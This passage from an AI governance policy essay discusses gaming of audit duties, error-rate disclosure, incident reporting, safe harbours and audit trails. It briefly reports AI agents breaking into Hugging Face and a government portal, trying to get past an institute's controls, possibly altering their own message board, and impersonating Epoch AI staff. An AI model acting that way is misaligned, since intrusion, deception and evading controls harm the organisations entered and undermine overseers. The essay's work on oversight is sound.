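Punishing every gap as if it were deliberate could discourage disclosure. Employers that publish an audit already take a legal risk that those that publish nothing avoid. If DCWP fined only companies with flawed audits, because those are the easiest to find, the others would have another reason not to publish.

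### Countermeasures

The table sets out the main ways to game each kind of duty, with a countermeasure for each.

| How an organisation can game the duty | Countermeasure | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Log too little | Require a minimum set of fields, and have an outside auditor run harmless test actions | Untested for AI agents' logs |
| Log too much to read | Have the regulator pick a case and make the company reconstruct it by a deadline | Hugging Face used AI to analyse 17,000 actions within hours, but METR's AI analysts made mistakes |
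| Tidy up records before an audit | Regularly post hashes outside the company, and inspect without warning | Public logs deter secret changes to website certificates, but hashes can't expose entries that were false from the start |
| Publish boilerplate | Ask specific questions and send back blank or vague answers | Mixed: training-data summaries vary widely in quality even with an official EU template |
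| Publish only good results | Keep all audits in a permanent central archive | Gerchick and colleagues propose this but have not tested it |
| Claim that the duty doesn't apply | Require a signed statement giving the reasons | Emails to New York employers produced 26 replies and two audits that the students had missed |
| Work towards the published measure | Use undisclosed tests, and check outcomes that the company doesn't control | Hospital records cast doubt on the health benefits of restaurant grades in Los Angeles |

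A central archive would stop employers from overwriting old audits, but not from withholding an unfavourable one. To prevent that, auditors could register each audit with the regulator before they start. If a registered audit never appeared in the archive, the regulator would know to ask for it.

A signed statement explaining why there was no audit would give people a claim they could check, whereas posting nothing leaves the reason unclear. An employer could still lie, but it would risk more than by posting nothing, much as Cruise faced a criminal fine for a false report about its driverless car. The statement would also help honest employers, because applicants could see their reason.

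A regulator with few staff could check a random sample of these statements. Suppose 3,000 employers claim that the law doesn't apply to them, and 10% of the claims are false. If the regulator investigates 30 and judges each correctly, it has about a 96% chance of catching at least one false claim, and it can roughly estimate how common they are. But each employer has only a 1% chance of being investigated, so even a fine of $547,500 would have an expected cost of about $5,500, which may be less than the price of an audit. Random checks would therefore deter few employers unless the city also raised its penalties or used complaints and other leads to choose whom to investigate.

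## When should regulators require one approach, the other or both?

An employer in New York that decides for itself whether the city's audit law applies has a conflict of interest. Cofone and Strandburg start from such conflicts and work out when a regulator should overrule a company that wants to keep its systems secret. Their argument mainly concerns systems that make decisions about people, such as whom to interview or lend to. Regulators also have to deal with incidents, which a company may not report candidly if it expects to be punished for doing so.

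### Why companies prefer secrecy

Cofone and Strandburg see private lenders and employers as working partly for the public because laws against discrimination require them to decide fairly. But outsiders see only the decisions and can't tell how much effort went into getting them right.

A company can put its own interests first when it designs or buys a system. A lender can't know in advance who will repay, so it uses a score as a proxy, or stand-in. A more accurate score costs the lender money, while much of the harm from its mistakes falls on the people it wrongly refuses. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of PredPol, which predicts crimes. Police departments would complain if it missed a crime but had little reason to complain about false alarms. One analysis found that more than 99% of its predictions were false alarms.

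Disclosing how the system works exposes the company to risks such as lawsuits and stronger competition, while applicants and the public get most of the benefits. Even a company with a good system is therefore likely to want more secrecy than the public should accept.

### What error rates reveal

A lender can mistakenly refuse someone who would have repaid or approve someone who will default. Cofone and Strandburg want companies to publish the rate of each mistake for each group of people. In this invented example, 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan.

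| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 600 | 600 |
| Would repay, but wrongly refused | 30 (5%) | 120 (20%) |
| Would default | 400 | 400 |
| Would default, but wrongly approved | 120 (30%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| All mistakes | 150 (15%) | 150 (15%) |
| All approvals | 690 (69%) | 510 (51%) |

The lender could truthfully advertise that its model is 85% accurate for both groups, even though a person who would repay is four times as likely to be refused in Group B as in Group A. Cofone and Strandburg describe the same pattern in COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its overall error rates were similar for Black and white defendants, but its mistakes were more likely to hurt Black defendants and help white defendants.

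Under their proposal, such a pattern would create a rebuttable presumption in favour of further disclosure. The lender would have to justify the pattern or reveal more, starting with details like its data sources and what it designed the model to predict. The presumption isn't a finding of discrimination, and lopsided errors are sometimes justified. For example, wrongly denying food aid to a hungry family does more harm than wrongly granting it to a family that could manage without it.

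The lender might reply that it has less credit history for people in Group B and rejects applicants when it is unsure. That could explain the figures without justifying them. The lender saves the cost of gathering better data, while creditworthy people in Group B are denied loans. Cofone and Strandburg argue that society, not the lender, should decide whether that trade-off is acceptable.

The main practical difficulty is that the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can't count the 120. Cofone and Strandburg suggest estimating such errors by reviewing a sample of cases more thoroughly. They would also treat a company's failure to produce any error profile as a warning sign. If error rates are unavailable, a large gap in outcomes, such as approval rates of 69% and 51%, could trigger the presumption instead.

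New York's hiring audits already publish outcomes of this kind. These outcomes are easier to calculate than error rates but harder to interpret, because a gap between groups may partly reflect real differences between the applicants. A regulator should treat such a gap as a reason to ask questions.

### Does gaming justify secrecy?

Companies often say that people would game a system if they knew how it worked. According to Cofone and Strandburg, disclosure creates a serious risk of this only when four conditions hold. The proxy the system uses must be loose enough to exploit, the disclosure must concern something people can change, the change must be worth the effort and expense, and it must make people look more suitable without actually making them more suitable.

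They imagine a charity that wants to hire people committed to community service. If it requires five years of volunteering at ten hours a week, it can safely publish the rule, because few people without that commitment would do so much work to get the job. If it requires only ten hours in total, applicants can easily fake commitment, but the rule would be a poor test even if it were secret. Publication may also help people correct a mistake or become better qualified, which isn't gaming the rule.

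Their main exception is an accurate sign that people can change at will. If a gang learns that police know where it meets, it can meet somewhere else. Such cases may be rare in lending, but they are common in computer security. A rule that flags agents for contacting a certain server stops working when an attacker learns of it and switches servers. The details of such rules therefore belong in private audit trails.

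Companies can exploit published error profiles, although applicants can't. A lender could improve its figures by discouraging borderline borrowers from applying, just as New York's heart surgeons improved their published death rates by turning away sicker patients. The published figures should therefore cover everyone who asks about a loan, including those the lender discourages.

### Do trade secrets justify it?

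A trade secret benefits society if it lets a company recover the cost of a useful invention that rivals would otherwise copy. Cofone and Strandburg point out that a government agency building its own system has no such rivals. If the agency orders a custom system, the contract price can cover the cost of development. A commercial developer may also be able to rely on patents or a head start rather than secrecy.

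Rivals can normally take a product apart or invent something similar, which limits how long a secret lasts. They can't easily do this with a lending model, because its decisions are scattered among thousands of applicants and only the lender has all the data. So the secret may last much longer than the lender needs to recover its investment, and during that time the public can't judge whether the model works well.

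This argument rests on incentives, and Cofone and Strandburg don't measure how often companies exaggerate. Some evidence fits the argument. A judge criticised xAI for relying on generalisations when it claimed that California's training-data law would expose its secrets. The Canadian government's AI register contains little information, even though departments have few commercial rivals.

Cofone and Strandburg make a convincing case for disclosing a system's error rates, data sources and purpose. The case is weaker for publishing a model's full chain of thought, because others could use it to distill the model. Cofone and Strandburg also accept that secrecy is sometimes best, for instance when a system is easy to game and a better one would cost too much.

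### Proposals for incident reporting

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, made seven recommendations. The table pairs each with a problem from that year.

| GovAI's recommendation | Related problem |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | An Australian institute learned only in late September that OpenAI's agents had tried and failed to get past its controls |
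| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | OpenAI was testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI set the limits of METR's investigation |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent acted | Hugging Face had a detailed log but didn't know whose agents had attacked it |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | METR could not rule out that agents had altered their message board |
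| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | California's reporting rules contain none |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | OpenAI resumed testing two days after finding that agents controlled a software store, and agents reached the internet the next day |

Together, these measures would give investigators and regulators much better information. Regulators should add to the list a duty to notify the organisations an agent has entered, because the failure to do so was the most obvious one in the Medicare case.

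Near misses could also produce a lot of reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts them as incidents, and Paper Notes' summary of the study gives an estimate of 300 near misses for every harmful event. At that ratio, a regulator that received ten reports of harm a year would also receive 3,000 reports of near misses. The ratio for AI agents could be very different, but a regulator would probably need brief, standardised reports for most near misses and full investigations for a few.

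*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer, offers guidance on putting California's SB 53 and similar laws into practice. It addresses what it calls an evidence dilemma, in which governments may lock in bad rules if they regulate too early or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. It proposes letting companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the claims.

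The phrase comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which helped shape the debate before SB 53 passed. The report also raised the possibility of a public registry of AI incidents, according to a summary by the law firm FBM. SB 53 instead keeps individual incident reports confidential.

The law has done more to promote trust than verification. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from a US advocacy group, objects that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so the state must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* says that California needs stronger evaluation of AI systems and enough information about serious incidents. Its contributors know the field well, though some have since taken jobs with interested parties, including Anthropic and the state office that receives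 the incident reports.

Both proposals concentrate on the largest developers. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that this focus is too narrow. Coverage under New York's RAISE Act depends partly on the computing power used in training, but an agent built on a model trained with less computing power can still control a computer or move money. Matias and Zhang would base the rules on how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has. They cite a University of Toronto experiment showing that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

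Matias and Zhang want incident reporting to cover everyone in the supply chain, including deployers, because the developer of an open-weight model may never hear of an incident. Under that rule, Dana's employer might have to report her booking agent's mistake even though the model's developer knew nothing about it.

Matias and Zhang's argument about scope is sound, but a rule that covered every deployer could send a regulator more reports of small errors than it could handle. It would make sense to require deployers to notify affected people of any consequential mistake, but to report only severe or repeated ones to the regulator. Matias and Zhang also want reporting to be cheaper and to follow common standards, which would help small companies most.

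### Safe harbours and victims' evidence

A candid report that helps other developers prevent an incident can also help a victim win a lawsuit. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, because they may otherwise be reluctant to reveal anything that could be used against them.

Under the White House task force's November proposal to limit liability, agencies would give companies at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility if they voluntarily report cybersecurity problems in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026). The proposal concerns companies affected by AI-driven attacks, so it would clearly suit a victim such as Hugging Face. It is much less clear that it would protect a developer whose agents carried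 out the attack.

Protecting developers faces political resistance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the government would not shield AI labs from liability (Pringle, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, 2026). In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the legal scholar Zephyr Teachout complains that AI companies have sought immunity from laws against collusion and want federal law to override state rules. A safe harbour for incident reports could be much narrower than these protections, but that would depend on its wording.

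A safe harbour could help or hurt victims, depending on its terms. Suppose developers discover 100 intrusions in a year. Without a safe harbour, they report 20, and victims can use those reports in court. A safe harbour raises the number to 60 but prevents victims from using any of the reports. If the reports also stay confidential, the regulator learns about 40 more intrusions, while victims only lose evidence. If the safe harbour covers only developers that promptly notify victims, the victims of those 40 intrusions may learn that they have a claim.

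A fair safe harbour would therefore protect the report but not the facts in it. A victim could still obtain the logs and question engineers, but could not use the developer's analysis as an admission of fault. Because few victims could make sense of millions of log entries, the developer should also have to give them a short factual account that they can use in court. The protection shouldn't cover deliberate concealment, just as a pilot can't use a confidential report to escape punishment for an intentional violation.

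It is unclear whether companies need this protection. Fischer and Presta argue that developers mostly bear no responsibility when their agents hack other systems, partly because the main US anti-hacking law requires proof of intent. If so, companies have less to fear from a candid report than they might suggest, although California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives them more reason to worry.

Some organisations publish without any protection. In October 2026, the evaluation company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, and impersonated its staff. Both organisations then published detailed accounts, though no law required it. In *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, Neely (2026) argues that they were open because each was certain the other would publish.

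Two small organisations are weak evidence about how a large developer would behave. But Neely's explanation suggests another way to encourage reporting. If agents carried reliable identifiers, an organisation could work out whose agent had entered its systems, and the developer would gain less by staying silent. This would take nothing away from victims. Nor would an incentive IAPS describes, in which developers pay a deposit and gradually get it back if they take part in good faith.

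GovAI's suggestion of a pilot is sensible because so little is known. A regulator could offer a safe harbour for only some kinds of incident, then compare how many of each kind developers reported before anyone else discovered them.

### Between secrecy and publication

An independent audit lets an outsider examine private records without publishing them. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have one every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The public benefits most if the auditor must also publish a summary, whatever the result. Otherwise companies may withhold unfavourable audits, as some New York employers apparently did. The summary should state what the auditor could not examine and which problems the company hasn't fixed.

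A regulator could reduce the auditor's conflict of interest by choosing the auditor and charging the company a fee. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a different intermediary, an insurer that AI companies would own jointly and that would enforce standards and review incidents. Each company would have a financial reason to find weaknesses in the others, but they would all want to avoid bad publicity. The insurer could therefore supplement public disclosure but shouldn't replace it.

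Delayed publication suits information that is dangerous for a limited time. A developer could publish details of a security flaw after repairing it, with a fixed deadline so that the developer can't postpone publication by postponing the repair. Affected parties would still need an immediate warning. California's annual summary of incidents also delays publication, but for administrative reasons. From 2027, the state's attorney general must publish a similar summary of reports from developers' employees, according to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*. A large difference between the two summaries could be a sign that companies are leaving out incidents, although employees may report different kinds of problems.

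Vetted researchers can study material that is too sensitive to publish. Cofone and Strandburg describe "walled gardens", where qualified researchers may run only certain tests and must follow rules on using the results. This could work for chains of thought and training data. But a developer that chooses the researchers could favour friendly ones, and a strict confidentiality agreement could keep researchers from reporting what they find. A regulator should approve both the researchers and the terms, and let the researchers publish their conclusions without the sensitive details.

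### A practical test

Five questions can help a regulator choose among these options:

1. **Can an identifiable person or organisation act on the information?** If so, require prompt notice that tells them how to protect themselves or seek a correction.
2. **Would publication add danger?** If so, keep the dangerous details private, at least until the developer has dealt with the problem.
3. **Is the record-holder conflicted?** If so, give an independent body access to the original records and require safeguards against later changes.
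4. **Is the harm visible only in aggregate?** If so, publish figures that outsiders can compare.
5. **Would reporters fall silent?** If so, protect honest reports within limits, and collect records automatically where possible.

In the Medicare case, Services Australia could have secured its portal, so it needed a warning as soon as OpenAI found the intrusion. Publishing the flaw before the agency fixed it would have increased the danger. OpenAI had an interest in how people saw the incident, so an independent investigator should have been able to examine its logs. The test therefore supports notifying the agency in August, investigating privately, and publishing after the repair.

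The table applies the questions to the four kinds of record. "E" marks answers based mainly on evidence, and "J" marks those based mainly on judgement.

| | Agent action logs | Chains of thought | Model provenance | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone act on it? | Yes, if they learn what the agent did to them (E) | Rarely without expert help (J) | Yes, if artists can check for their work and buyers can identify parent models (J) | Yes, affected organisations can secure their systems (E) |
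| Would publication add danger? | Yes, full logs can expose personal data and security flaws (E) | Yes, rivals could train on the full text (E) | Little for the names of major sources, more for full datasets (J) | Sometimes, until the developer fixes the flaw (J) |
| Is the holder conflicted? | Often, if it also runs the agent (J) | Yes, the developer controls who can check its claims (E) | Yes, naming a source can invite a lawsuit (J) | Yes, Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports (E) |
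| Is harm visible only in aggregate? | For bias, yes (E) | A decline in how much the text reveals is (E) | Usually not (J) | Repeated faults often are (E) |
| Would reporters fall silent? | Companies might log less (J) | Pressure to look good could make the text less revealing (E) | Companies might describe their data more vaguely (J) | Individuals might, but the effect on companies is uncertain (J) |
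| Suggested rule (J) | Tamper-evident private log, notice to affected parties, published error rates for decisions about people | Private storage, access for independent evaluators, published measures | Published names of major sources and parent models, private supporting records, a way to check for a work | Prompt notice and confidential report, publication after repair |

Much of the evidence about AI comes from a few incidents or from companies' own tests, so it is weaker than the restaurant and surgery studies, which compared what happened before and after publication. The evidence that rivals train on other models' output comes largely from American developers and the US government.

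Two answers can also support opposite approaches. When a failure inside a developer has no outside victim, the developer has a conflict of interest and may not report it. A safe harbour might encourage a report, but a regulator relying on one would still know only what the developer chose to tell it. For these incidents, regulators should require a private audit trail and send independent inspectors to examine it regularly, whether or not the developer has reported anything.
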